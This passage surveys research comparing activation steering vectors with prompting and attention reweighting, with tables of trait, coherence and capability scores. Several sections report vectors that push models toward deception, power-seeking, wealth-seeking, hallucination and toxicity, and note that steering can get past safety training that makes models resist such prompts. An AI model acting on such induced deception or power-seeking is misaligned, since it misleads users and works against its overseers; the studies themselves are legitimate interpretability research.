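Early steering studies usually tested a handful of traits, such as honesty or sycophancy. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary answers. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so a concept's full set cost less than a cent. Wu and colleagues also released training data for about 16,000 concepts. Adding a trait is therefore cheap if someone can describe it.

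Getting the vectors to work was harder. The table shows scores averaged over two layers in each model. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The steering score runs from 0 to 2, and even a fluent, relevant answer gets 0 if it leaves out the concept.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
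| Linear classifier | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Instruction in the prompt | – | 0.89 |

A direction that detects a concept very well can still do little to make a model produce it. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 did better because it trains one vector both to recognise the concept and to make answers containing it more likely.

Heyman and Vandeputte's constant vectors, trained to imitate an instruction and added at every layer, scored far higher than difference in means on the same two models, so the low score for difference in means is not the upper limit for fixed vectors.

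Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn, without labelled examples, to break hidden states into a large set of directions. They matter for coverage because they find directions that nobody named beforehand. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated them. In their tests, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored 0.62 on AxBench. But this required a supervised procedure to select and label the right directions, so someone still had to specify the trait before using it.

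### Thirty-six writing styles

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested which traits respond best to steering. They took 36 preferences from PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing, and used the persona-vector procedure to make a vector for each in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They tuned each vector separately, trying whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20 on five questions. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, they kept the one with the highest trait score, then searched around that strength in steps of 0.1. The final scores come from the same kind of questions and the same judge as the tuning, so they measure the vectors under favourable conditions.

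Even so, the results varied widely. Some traits ranked in the top ten or the bottom ten in both models:

| Top ten in both models | Bottom ten in both models |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Rhyme |
| Step-by-step structure | Screenplay |
| Formal tone | Third person |
| Informal tone | Tweet |
| Rhetorical questions | Questions and answers |
| Capitals for emphasis | Conditional expressions |

For other traits, success depended on the model. Emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, and the reverse was true of onomatopoeia. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often left the trait out.

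Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that shape the whole text and that models already tend to show. It works less well for unusual devices that matter only in certain places. Rhyme, for example, matters mostly at the ends of lines, but the vector is applied just as strongly in the middle.

Rhyme is also a good test of Kang and Kim's claim that the best direction shifts as the text develops. The model needs a word like "night" after a line ending in "light", and one like "free" after a line ending in "sea", so no fixed direction can favour the right word both times. A vector could still work by putting the model into a general state of writing verse and leaving the choice of words to later layers, as a prompt does, but the vectors in this study evidently didn't do this well.

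The explanation doesn't fit every trait. Rhetorical questions and capitals scored well even though they appear only in certain places, and the third person scored badly even though it affects a whole text. The model's familiarity with a trait may matter more, since chat models often write bullet points without any steering. But this also makes the ranking harder to interpret, because the scores don't subtract what the unsteered model would have scored and so may overstate the bullet-point vector's effect.

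Subbiah and colleagues tested only two fairly small models and acknowledge that finer tuning could improve some results. A language model scored the traits. Chen and colleagues had checked its scores against human judgments for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but not for rhyme or screenplays.

### Dispositions and identities

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared 50 behaviours in five categories. They made each vector from 200 examples with the persona-vector procedure, added it at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. The table compares steering with telling the same model, in a prompt, what to be.

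| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Deception, power-seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of person | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results in the fifth category, style and format, were mixed. Steering could make the model use double spacing, but prompting was often better at producing capital letters.

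Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. Llama has that knowledge, because it scored 89.1 when the prompt named the person, so the vector seems to have failed to elicit it. When a name is in the prompt, later tokens can attend to it whenever a biographical detail would help. A vector averaged over answers by "Marie Curie" may keep their tone but lose most of the details.

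Bas and Novak used one layer for every behaviour, and they say that other layers might work better for the categories that did badly. The comparison for misaligned behaviour may make steering look better than it is, because safety training can make a model resist a prompt that tells it to deceive people. The vector for hallucination beat prompting by more than 60 points.

The order of the categories is uncertain too. In a separate analysis of steering strength, Bas and Novak found that types of person and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower. Public figures came last in both analyses, which makes their ranking the most reliable of the findings about categories.

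Steering also made responses much less coherent and relevant than prompting did in this study. Coherence averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the question averaged 44 with steering and around 80 with prompting. These averages cover all the trials, which seem to include steering strengths far above the best ones, so a well-tuned vector would probably score higher on both measures.

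### Surface features can be the hardest

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* that simple features, such as emojis, were harder to steer than personas. They tested 50 surface features, 50 behaviours (such as asking a clarifying question), and 50 personas, topics and general styles. They steered three small models on 50 prompts at many strengths, which produced 1.4 million replies. A judge model labelled each reply as too weakly steered, successfully steered or too strongly steered.

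The table shows the percentage of successful replies for difference-in-means vectors.

| Model | Surface features | Things a reply does | Personas, topics and styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

This seems to conflict with the 36-trait study's good results for bullet points and capitals. The results differ partly because Fan and colleagues excluded cases where the unsteered reply already showed the feature, which removes the advantage of familiar styles.

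The percentages also count every strength tested, not only the best one. With 45 strengths, a feature that works at five of them succeeds 11% of the time and one that works at 15 succeeds 33%, even if both work perfectly at the right setting. Surface features may simply work over a narrower range of strengths. In one example, a reply about machine learning gained a few emojis at a suitable strength but became an endless row of them when the strength was too high. A low percentage therefore means that a trait is hard to steer without tuning the strength, not that no vector can produce it.

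### The same vector on different inputs

An average score can also hide cases where steering has the opposite of its intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed this early on in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of two-choice questions. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the trait-matching answer, in logits, changed with steering strength, and called the slope steerability.

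Suppose that raising the vector's strength by 1 adds 2 to the preference on one question and subtracts 1 from it on another. The average steerability is positive, at 0.5, even though the vector made the second answer worse. Tan and colleagues called questions like the second one anti-steerable, and found that they made up almost half of the questions for several behaviours.

Part of the variation came from irrelevant features of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was option A and others when it was option B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the two in the training examples. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7B-Chat also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the behaviour or its examples than on the particular model.

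Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors made without these instructions often still worked when the instructions were added, but less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem in practice because people mainly want to steer a model when it doesn't already behave as they wish.

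These results come from older models and answers of a single letter or word. They show that vectors can be unreliable, but later studies of longer written answers are better evidence of how reliable vectors are in ordinary use.

### From questions to summaries and emails

The vectors in the 36-trait study came from answers to general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. Subbiah and colleagues then used them to steer 125 summaries of news, films and other material, and 100 emails. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries. Headers and the second person transferred badly in both models, while the tweet style, which had failed on the general questions, became much stronger. The researchers suggest that style is harder to add to a summary because summaries are usually impersonal.

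The drop has at least two other possible causes. The general questions and the writing tasks had different judges and scoring scales, so some of the drop may come from the scoring. The steering strengths were also tuned on the general questions, and a longer source text might need stronger steering.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had more success with summaries in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They made vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity from 100 pairs of texts each. They then tested a range of strengths on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The vectors changed the summaries' topic, sentiment and readability, so a vector made from separate examples can transfer to a new task, at least for a broad property and with a suitable strength.

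Toxicity hardly changed until the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent. The summaries then tended to become loops of toxic words, probably because safety training had made coherent toxic text unlikely. This seems to conflict with Bas and Novak's finding that misaligned behaviour is easy to steer. Safety training may suppress insults much more thoroughly than it suppresses hallucination or sycophancy.

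Strong steering also made the summaries less accurate. Models pushed strongly towards positive sentiment sometimes invented good news, and a push towards negative sentiment produced invented bad news. Steering for sentiment caused more of these errors than steering for readability. Measuring fluency alone would not detect them.

Combining steering with prompting gave the best results. In Gemma-3-12B, steering alone took a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point on a scale from −1 to 1, but 0.5 was enough with a matching instruction in the prompt. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that made smaller models incoherent, so tests on 7- or 8-billion-parameter models may exaggerate the side effects of steering.

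### Predicting success

Gaps in coverage would matter less if researchers could tell in advance which vectors will work, because they could then prompt or fine-tune the model for the remaining traits. Bas and Novak found that one plausible predictor, the distance between examples with and without the trait, did not predict how well steering worked across their 50 behaviours (the correlation was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero).

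Braun, however, found that clearer separation between the two groups of hidden states did predict success. The findings may differ because Bas and Novak measured the distance between the groups' averages, while Braun measured how well that difference separates the groups. Groups whose averages are 10 units apart can still overlap heavily if each spreads over 20 units, but groups only 2 units apart can be cleanly separate if each spreads over half a unit.

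The amount of data used to make a vector also matters. In Bas and Novak's example of a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples allowed stronger steering before text quality collapsed. Some apparent limits on coverage may therefore come from vectors made with too little data.

Fan and colleagues take a different approach and predict the outcome once the model has begun to write. Their method, SteerBoost, works as follows:

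1. Steer the model and let it write six tokens.
2. Run the same six tokens through the unsteered model.
3. Compare the two sets of hidden states at several layers, including how far they differ and whether the difference points along the steering vector.
4. Give these measurements to a set of decision trees, which predict whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong.

For difference-in-means vectors, SteerBoost had a macro-F1 score of about 0.8 on concepts from its training data and 0.72 on 30 new ones. F1 combines the share of a method's predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this over the three outcomes, so a method can't score well by always predicting the most common one. SteerBoost caught about nine in ten cases of oversteering, but it often classified successful steering as too weak.

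SteerBoost can reduce the computation needed for tuning by ranking the possible strengths for a prompt, so that the model writes full replies only for the most promising ones. With up to 20 tries, this found a successful setting 98% as often as an exhaustive search, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

More than 75% of the predictive information came from the first two tokens. If vectors failed mainly because the best direction shifted later in the text, the outcome should be harder to predict that early. Many failures therefore seem to have an earlier cause, such as an unsuitable strength or a poor vector. But the prompts were single requests, so the result provides little evidence about long conversations in which the context changes.

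### Several traits at once

A user may want more than one trait at once, such as an email that is formal, brief and sympathetic. Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of applying two vectors together. The first removes the part of one vector that overlaps with the other, then adds both. The second applies each vector at its own layer. The third averages the two at their tuned strengths, and the fourth scales both to length 1, averages them and multiplies the result by a shared strength.

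The table shows how many points of trait expression were lost compared with steering each trait alone, along with the coherence of the text.

| Method | Loss, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Loss, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove overlap | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average at tuned strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Equal lengths, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
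| Equal lengths, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Only the methods with equal lengths kept coherence above 75, and one trait often dominated the other. With four traits in the summaries and emails, most methods produced little or none of the desired style.

Some of this decline comes from dividing a fixed strength among more vectors. The equal-length method gives each of n vectors 1/n of the shared strength, which Subbiah and colleagues set to twice the average length of the original vectors. Each trait therefore gets a push of about one average vector length in a pair and half that in a set of four, although single vectors had tuned strengths of roughly 1 to 5. The text also became more coherent as traits were added, and the researchers suggest that the shared strength should rise with the number of vectors.

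Weaker pushes can't be the only cause, because both models still lost trait expression and became incoherent when each vector acted at its own layer with full strength. One likely cause is overlap between the vectors. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding both gives a push of 1.6 along each of them, which may be too much. Adding the first and subtracting the second leaves a push of only 0.4 along the first.

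Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, point to another cause. The first vector changes the hidden states that reach later layers, but the second vector is computed from a model without that change. Their method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, computes the vectors in order. It trains a linear classifier for the first trait and uses its weights as the vector. For the second trait, it trains the classifier on a mixture of ordinary hidden states and states shifted by the first vector at random strengths. The third classifier's training data includes shifts from both earlier vectors, and so on. Each new vector therefore has to work whether or not the earlier ones are active.

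They tested the method on the Big Five, a standard model of personality with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In Llama-3-8B, they tried to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness at the same time. Trait scores run from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model and tends to rise as the text becomes incoherent.

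| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Because the vectors don't change once training ends, this is strong evidence that fixed vectors can be combined. But the model only had to respond to 44 statements about itself, such as whether it is talkative, in fewer than 15 words each, which is easier than keeping up three writing styles through a whole email. Hoppe and colleagues also say that the more traits are active, the less strongly each one can safely be pushed. In a poster on the work, they suggest that an AI agent could switch between combinations to suit its task, which would make a prepared set of traits more adaptable.

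*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that personality vectors are already close to perpendicular, so people can add and subtract them directly. These vectors scored an average of 9.60 on PersonalityBench, almost the same as the 9.61 from fine-tuning. Hoppe and colleagues, however, found clear overlap between vectors they had trained separately, especially for extraversion and openness.

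A third study supports the view that the traits overlap. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) found that three dimensions accounted for 93% to 96% of the variation among the five trait vectors in four models. If the vectors were perpendicular and equal in length, three dimensions would account for at most 75%. The overlap may depend on how researchers make the vectors, so even if one set combines well, another may not.

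### Choosing a layer for each trait

Some failures may come from steering at the wrong layer. Subbiah and colleagues tried two layers, and Bas and Novak used one. Bhandari and colleagues instead choose a layer for each trait by adding a tiny push at every layer and measuring how much it changes the probabilities of the next token. For each prompt, they repeat a simpler version of this test to find the layer that responds most to that prompt. They then steer at both layers, with 80% of the weight on the trait's layer and 20% on the prompt's.

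Steering at both layers gave a larger gap between high and low versions of a trait than steering at either alone. In Llama-3-8B, the average gap was 2.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Extraversion, for example, scored 2.7 without steering, and steering could raise it to 4.5 or lower it to 1.5. The layer can therefore change with the prompt while the trait's direction stays the same.

Even with this method, the effect of steering on the Big Five traits varied between models. Steering raised neuroticism from 1.6 to 4.0 in Llama-3-8B, but only from 1.0 to 2.0 in Ministral-8B. In Qwen-14B, steering toward higher agreeableness slightly lowered it, from 3.9 to 3.7.

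Other steering methods may control these traits less reliably. In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta compared several interventions in small Llama models and found that adding a vector was the only one that reliably raised and lowered all five.

### Does attention reweighting cover more traits?

Attention reweighting doesn't need a vector for each trait. All 36 preferences from PLUME, including those for rhyme and screenplays, can be written as instructions, and a user could mark any of them as the instruction span. The method can therefore accept a much wider range of requests than a library of vectors can, though its ability to fulfil them depends on what the model does with the instruction.

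Prompting results roughly show where reweighting would start. In the four categories for which Bas and Novak report averages, prompting Llama gave scores between 69 and 89, while steering gave scores between 51 and 91. Prompting was more consistent across kinds of trait and did best on the identities that vectors handled worst, so reweighting would have little to add there. It might help more with traits that a prompt expresses weakly, but SpotLight did not improve results on constraints that asked a model to be helpful or supportive, so reweighting won't always be enough.

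Reweighting might also have an advantage when a user wants several traits. The model can attend to one instruction while writing the start of an email and to another while writing the end, whereas two vectors added at the same layer add up to a single vector. The instructions would still compete for attention, and the model would have to reconcile them.

The published tests don't settle which approach covers more traits. AxBench and the studies of 36, 50 and 150 traits did not include attention reweighting. The main tests of PASTA, SpotLight, SEKA, PRISM-Δ and DIRECTER focus on explicit constraints, facts and short editing tasks, and include little on personality. IFEval has a fairly long list of constraints, but most concern format.

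Researchers could test this directly with PLUME by putting its preferences in the prompt, emphasising one to four of them, and scoring the summaries and emails with the judge that Subbiah and colleagues used. They would also need scores for the same prompts without emphasis, because the instructions alone might produce a good result.

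## Which does better when both are tested on the same tasks?

Scores from different steering papers are hard to compare, but Luo and colleagues ran eight steering methods on the same tasks. Some act on the residual stream and others inside attention, and some adapt to the input. The comparison tests whether a vector does less damage inside attention than outside it, but it doesn't include attention reweighting.

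### How query steering moves attention

Luo and colleagues began with query steering, in which a vector added to a head's queries changes only the attention scores. For each head and each generated token, they found the smallest set of tokens that gets 80% of the unsteered model's attention. They call this the focus set and the remaining tokens the tail. In contexts of about 250 tokens, focus sets had fewer than 30 tokens.

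They then steered the model and measured how the focus set's share changed:

ΔM = focus set's share with steering − its share without steering

A negative ΔM means that attention has moved from the focus set to the tail. When a power-seeking vector was applied to ordinary maths, reading and reasoning prompts, the focus set lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases and at least 25 points in 10%, where a case is one head at one generated token. The figures for prompts about power were similar, at 29% and 8%, so the vector disrupts attention whether or not the trait is relevant.

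In one maths problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the customer wants to add a tip of one fifth. With the power-seeking vector, Llama-3.1-8B replied that the problem didn't give the cost of the pizza. Over 100 problems, the vector cut accuracy from 75% to 53%, and 11 answers wrongly stated that information was missing. The unsteered model never made this error. These errors explain at most half of the drop, so the vector must also have caused less obvious mistakes.

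### SKOP: blocking only the harmful shifts

A query vector can affect the model only by moving attention, so a remedy that stopped it from moving attention at all would also remove the steering.

Luo and colleagues therefore block only the shifts between the focus set and the tail. Their method, SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), still lets attention move within each group. It works as follows:

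1. Run the unsteered model on a set of ordinary prompts and record each head's keys.
2. Subtract the keys of tail tokens from the keys of focus tokens, and call each difference Δk.
3. Compute the matrix Σ, the average of Δk Δkᵀ. For a steering vector r with strength λ, the average squared change in the score gap between focus and tail tokens is λ² rᵀΣr / d, where d is the key dimension.
4. Find the few directions that account for 90% of Σ and remove them from r.
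5. Do this only in the 20% of heads where r changes the gap most for its length, and use the original vectors elsewhere.

Suppose two focus tokens have keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), and a tail token has the key (0, 0). The first axis accounts for 90% of Σ. If r is (−1, 1), SKOP removes the first number and leaves (0, 1). With unsteered scores of 2, 2 and 0, and λ set so that each score changes by r · k, the attention weights are:

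| Vector | First focus token | Second focus token | Tail token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Original | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| SKOP | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The original vector moves much of the attention to the tail token, while SKOP's vector only changes the balance between the two focus tokens. Luo and colleagues suspect that shifts of this kind produce most of the remaining steering effect, but they haven't tested this directly.

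With SKOP, 10% of cases in the real model lost at least 10 points of attention, down from 31%. On the 100 maths problems, accuracy was 70%, and the answers were almost as power-seeking as with the original vector (2.43 against 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 4).

SKOP also shortens the vectors slightly, so its benefit could have come from weaker steering. To test this, Luo and colleagues shortened the original vectors in the same heads to the length of SKOP's, without changing their direction. Truthfulness scores were almost identical, at 64.5 and 64.1, but average accuracy on commonsense and maths questions was 36.4% with the shortened vectors and 62.6% with SKOP. Much of the loss of accuracy therefore came from a part of the vector that contributed little to the steering. Like the original vector, SKOP's stays fixed during a reply.

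### Eight methods on the same tasks

The main comparison used three traits from test questions written by language models: power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (here, a readiness to depart from being helpful, honest and harmless). GPT-4o scored each trait from 1 to 4. Luo and colleagues also measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA, then tested the steered models on science and maths questions. The table gives the average of the three trait scores and shows the other results as percentages.

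| Method | Where it acts | Three traits | Truthfulness | Science | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Difference in means | Residual stream | 2.46 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| CAST | Residual stream | 2.08 | 58.2 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| Inference-time intervention | Head outputs | 2.44 | 66.8 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| SADI | Head outputs | 2.43 | 75.9 | 48.8 | 58.6 |
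| Attention-input steering | Input to attention | 2.72 | 81.6 | 15.8 | 10.2 |
| Angular steering | Input to attention | 2.12 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| Query steering | Queries | 2.61 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | Queries | 2.60 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

The outcome depends on the method as well as the location. At every site, a constant vector severely damaged maths performance, while another method did much less damage. At the head outputs, for example, accuracy was 20.6% with inference-time intervention, which adds a constant vector, and 58.6% with SADI, which scales the input's existing activations.

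Some methods preserve maths ability partly by steering less. CAST switches on only for certain inputs, and angular steering rotates the activations only when they already point towards the trait. Both had weak effects on the traits. Weak steering can't explain SADI's result, because SADI matched inference-time intervention on the three traits and beat it by 9 points on truthfulness. This supports Kang and Kim's view that adapting to the input helps. But although SADI did better on truthfulness, SKOP kept even more of the model's ability with fixed vectors.

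The 14.0% for the residual stream probably exaggerates the harm of ordinary persona steering. Luo and colleagues added a vector at every layer, whereas persona vectors are usually added at one. They also chose each method's strength only to maximise the trait, then used that strength on the science and maths questions. A lower strength would have preserved more of the model's ability. This affects the comparison between query steering and SKOP less, because Luo and colleagues varied the strength of both, and SKOP preserved ability much better as the strength rose.

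The maths test had only 100 problems, so the 8-point gap between SADI and SKOP may be partly chance. SKOP might also have had an unfair advantage, because a quarter of the 4,000 prompts used to prepare it came from the same maths dataset. But when Luo and colleagues prepared it with only general instructions, its average accuracy over four ability tests was 52.4%, compared with 55.5% with the usual mixture and 26.6% for plain query steering.

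Results were similar on Gemma-9B. Maths accuracy fell from 79.0% to 16.8% with residual-stream vectors and to 20.4% with query steering, but only to 55.1% with SADI and 66.4% with SKOP.

### Longer prompts

Luo and colleagues also tested whether steering still works in a long context. They hid a piece of information in filler text and asked Llama to find it, while steering it to put its answer in quotation marks. They made the steering vector by comparing activations with and without that instruction. The table shows how often the model used quotation marks and how often it found the information, in percent, for prompts of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.

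| Method | Quotation marks: 1K / 4K / 16K | Information found: 1K / 4K / 16K |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 100.0 / 99.8 / 97.8 |
| Query steering | 88.5 / 65.5 / 36.4 | 99.5 / 89.1 / 72.6 |
| Attention-input steering | 89.6 / 74.9 / 65.8 | 98.3 / 79.9 / 55.7 |
| SKOP | 84.6 / 79.8 / 71.6 | 99.8 / 95.0 / 88.2 |

Query steering became less effective and more harmful as the prompt grew. This may be partly because a longer prompt has more unimportant tokens that the vector might steer attention towards. Attention-input steering also adds a constant to the values, and this part of its effect doesn't depend on where the model attends. That may be why it kept producing quotation marks while retrieval got worse.

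SKOP's fixed vectors held up much better, so some of the trouble with long contexts comes from a correctable fault in the vector. But the test covered only one format in one model, and the desired behaviour stayed the same throughout. It also lacked an obvious baseline, asking for quotation marks in the prompt.

### Attention reweighting against concept vectors

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, compared three attention-reweighting methods directly with hidden-state steering. Two were PASTA and SpotLight. The third was their own, InstABoost, which adds the same bonus B to the score of every instruction token, in every head and layer:

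s′ₜⱼ = sₜⱼ + B, if token j is in the instruction span

This multiplies the token's unnormalised attention weight by exp(B). They tried multipliers from 1 to 20 and used separate validation examples to choose the best one for each task.

For hidden-state steering, they used five methods, each with a vector built from examples. One used the ordinary difference in means, another used the weights of a linear classifier, and two used principal components, the directions in which the examples vary most. The fifth removed a direction from the hidden state instead of adding one. They tried several middle layers and a range of strengths, and rejected settings that scored below 1 out of 2 for fluency on the validation examples.

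The tasks included six emotions, power-seeking, wealth-seeking, less toxic text, trivia and truthfulness. The table gives success rates in percent for Llama-3-8B, with the two vectors that did best on the emotion tasks.

| Method | Emotions | Power and wealth | Less toxic | Trivia | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 | 16.0 | 5 | 52 | 66 |
| Difference in means | 52.7 | 1.5 | 21 | 47 | 68 |
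| Classifier vector | 27.0 | 58.0 | 48 | 50 | 68 |
| Instruction only | 69.3 | 86.0 | 64 | 52 | 73 |
| Instruction, PASTA | 82.3 | 88.5 | 58 | 46 | 66 |
| Instruction, SpotLight | 92.7 | 79.0 | 58 | 43 | 73 |
| Instruction, InstABoost | 88.0 | 92.5 | 62 | 52 | 73 |

InstABoost beat the vectors in every column, but much of its advantage came from the instruction. On power and wealth, the instruction alone accounts for 28 points of InstABoost's 34.5-point lead over the classifier vector. On emotions, it accounts for about 17 points of the 35-point lead over difference in means. In the last three columns, adding extra attention to the instruction did no better than the instruction alone.

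The vectors probably could have performed better, too. Difference-in-means vectors made power-seeking and wealth-seeking rarer than without steering, whereas Luo and colleagues increased both traits with the same kind of vector in a closely related model. Text steered with the surprise vector scored only 0.20 out of 2 for fluency in the final test, despite the fluency rule. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a prompt with extra emphasis beats a simple vector with limited tuning, but weak evidence about the better vectors other researchers have made.

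Even these vectors sometimes did better than both the instruction and InstABoost. For joy, difference in means succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 38% for the instruction and 66% for InstABoost. But a classifier judged only the emotion, not the quality of the answer. In one example, when asked who painted the Mona Lisa, the steered model cheerfully replied that it was a bot and hadn't painted it. In Gemma-7B, the classifier vector produced power-seeking answers to open questions 58% of the time, compared with 36% for the instruction and 34% for InstABoost.

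The two families also tended to fail in different ways. On the emotion tasks, fluency averaged 1.20 with difference in means, 1.42 with SpotLight, 1.74 with InstABoost and 1.76 with the instruction alone. At high strength, SpotLight's main problem was irrelevant answers. For example, when asked to define art while feeling sad, the model wrote about being sad instead of answering the question.

Guardieiro and colleagues explain this as competition for attention. An instruction needs enough weight to affect the answer, but too much weight suppresses the details of the question. SpotLight is especially risky because it raises the instruction's share in every head that falls short of its target. Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.1% of its attention because it serves some other function. With a target of 30%, SpotLight raises that share to about 23%. InstABoost with a multiplier of 19 raises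 it to only 1.9%, so the head can still serve its original function.

Unlike InstABoost, SpotLight recalculates its bonus at every token. InstABoost still did better on the power and wealth, toxicity and trivia tasks, so adapting the strength helps only if the rule for adapting it is good.

### Prompting as a common yardstick

Attention reweighting starts from a prompt, so it is worth using only if it improves on that prompt. Hidden-state steering can be held to the same standard. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 19 hidden-state methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma-2 models. It measured how strongly each method made the model express a concept, and combined eleven side effects, including losses of fluency, knowledge, maths ability and safety, into one score.

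No hidden-state method expressed the concepts more strongly than the best prompting method without causing more side effects. This comparison gives all eleven side effects equal weight, so someone who cares mainly about one of them might prefer a different method. Methods that trained their vectors generally had a better trade-off than difference in means.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether steering still worked when users wrote in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. The table shows some results for Gemma-2-2B. The first two columns are changes on scales from 0 to 2, measured in English. The last column is the share of each method's overall improvement that remained when the language changed. The overall score combines concept, relevance and fluency.

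| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 100% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 43% |

FLAS can change its steering direction at every token, but it lost more than half of its improvement. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, PSR, kept almost all of its improvement with one fixed direction per layer and a strength that varied by token. So a method that can change direction doesn't necessarily handle a new context better. The methods also differ in training and in how many layers they steer, so the results don't isolate the effect of changing direction.

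### What each method demands

Which method is most practical depends on what the developer already has: examples of the trait, a written instruction, or time to tune settings.

| Method | Examples of the trait | Other preparation | Main settings | Must the prompt state the wish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector | A few hundred answers | None | Layer and strength | No |
| SKOP | Yes | Ordinary prompts, once per model | Strength | No |
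| PASTA | No | Search for heads | Heads and scaling factor | Yes |
| SpotLight | No | None | Target share | Yes |
| InstABoost | No | None | Multiplier | Yes |
| DIRECTER | No | None | One default worked across tasks | Yes |

SKOP needs little extra preparation. Luo and colleagues processed 4,000 prompts in under five minutes on one GPU, and 250 prompts gave much of the benefit. Among hidden-state methods, Yang and colleagues found that difference in means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large part of their effect with only a few examples of a trait, while PSR and FLAS needed more examples.

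Attention reweighting can still require tuning, even when it is described as needing no examples. Guardieiro and colleagues needed validation examples to choose a multiplier for each task. DIRECTER avoids this step, but it has to rank the model's layers before each reply. Kang and Kim point out that this fixed overhead matters most when the reply is short.

Adding a fixed vector is fast at any length. SKOP takes very little extra time, since its projection can be applied to the vector in advance. Among the reweighting methods, InstABoost has the same problem with FlashAttention as PASTA and SpotLight, because the code Guardieiro and colleagues give for it edits the attention weights directly.

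A developer who controls the system prompt can easily write the instruction that reweighting needs. But both families of methods also need access to the model's internal computations. People who use a chatbot through a website don't have that access, though they can still write a better prompt.

### The missing comparisons

Li and colleagues, who developed SEKA, describe hidden-state steering as changing a model's knowledge and attention steering as controlling which parts of the input it attends to. Researchers who see the two as separate tools have less reason to test them against each other. Each of the four main comparisons leaves out something important.

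| Study | Instruction in the prompt | Attention reweighting | Fixed concept vectors | Adaptive hidden-state methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | No | No | Yes | CAST, SADI |
| Guardieiro and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kang and Kim | Yes | Yes | No | No |
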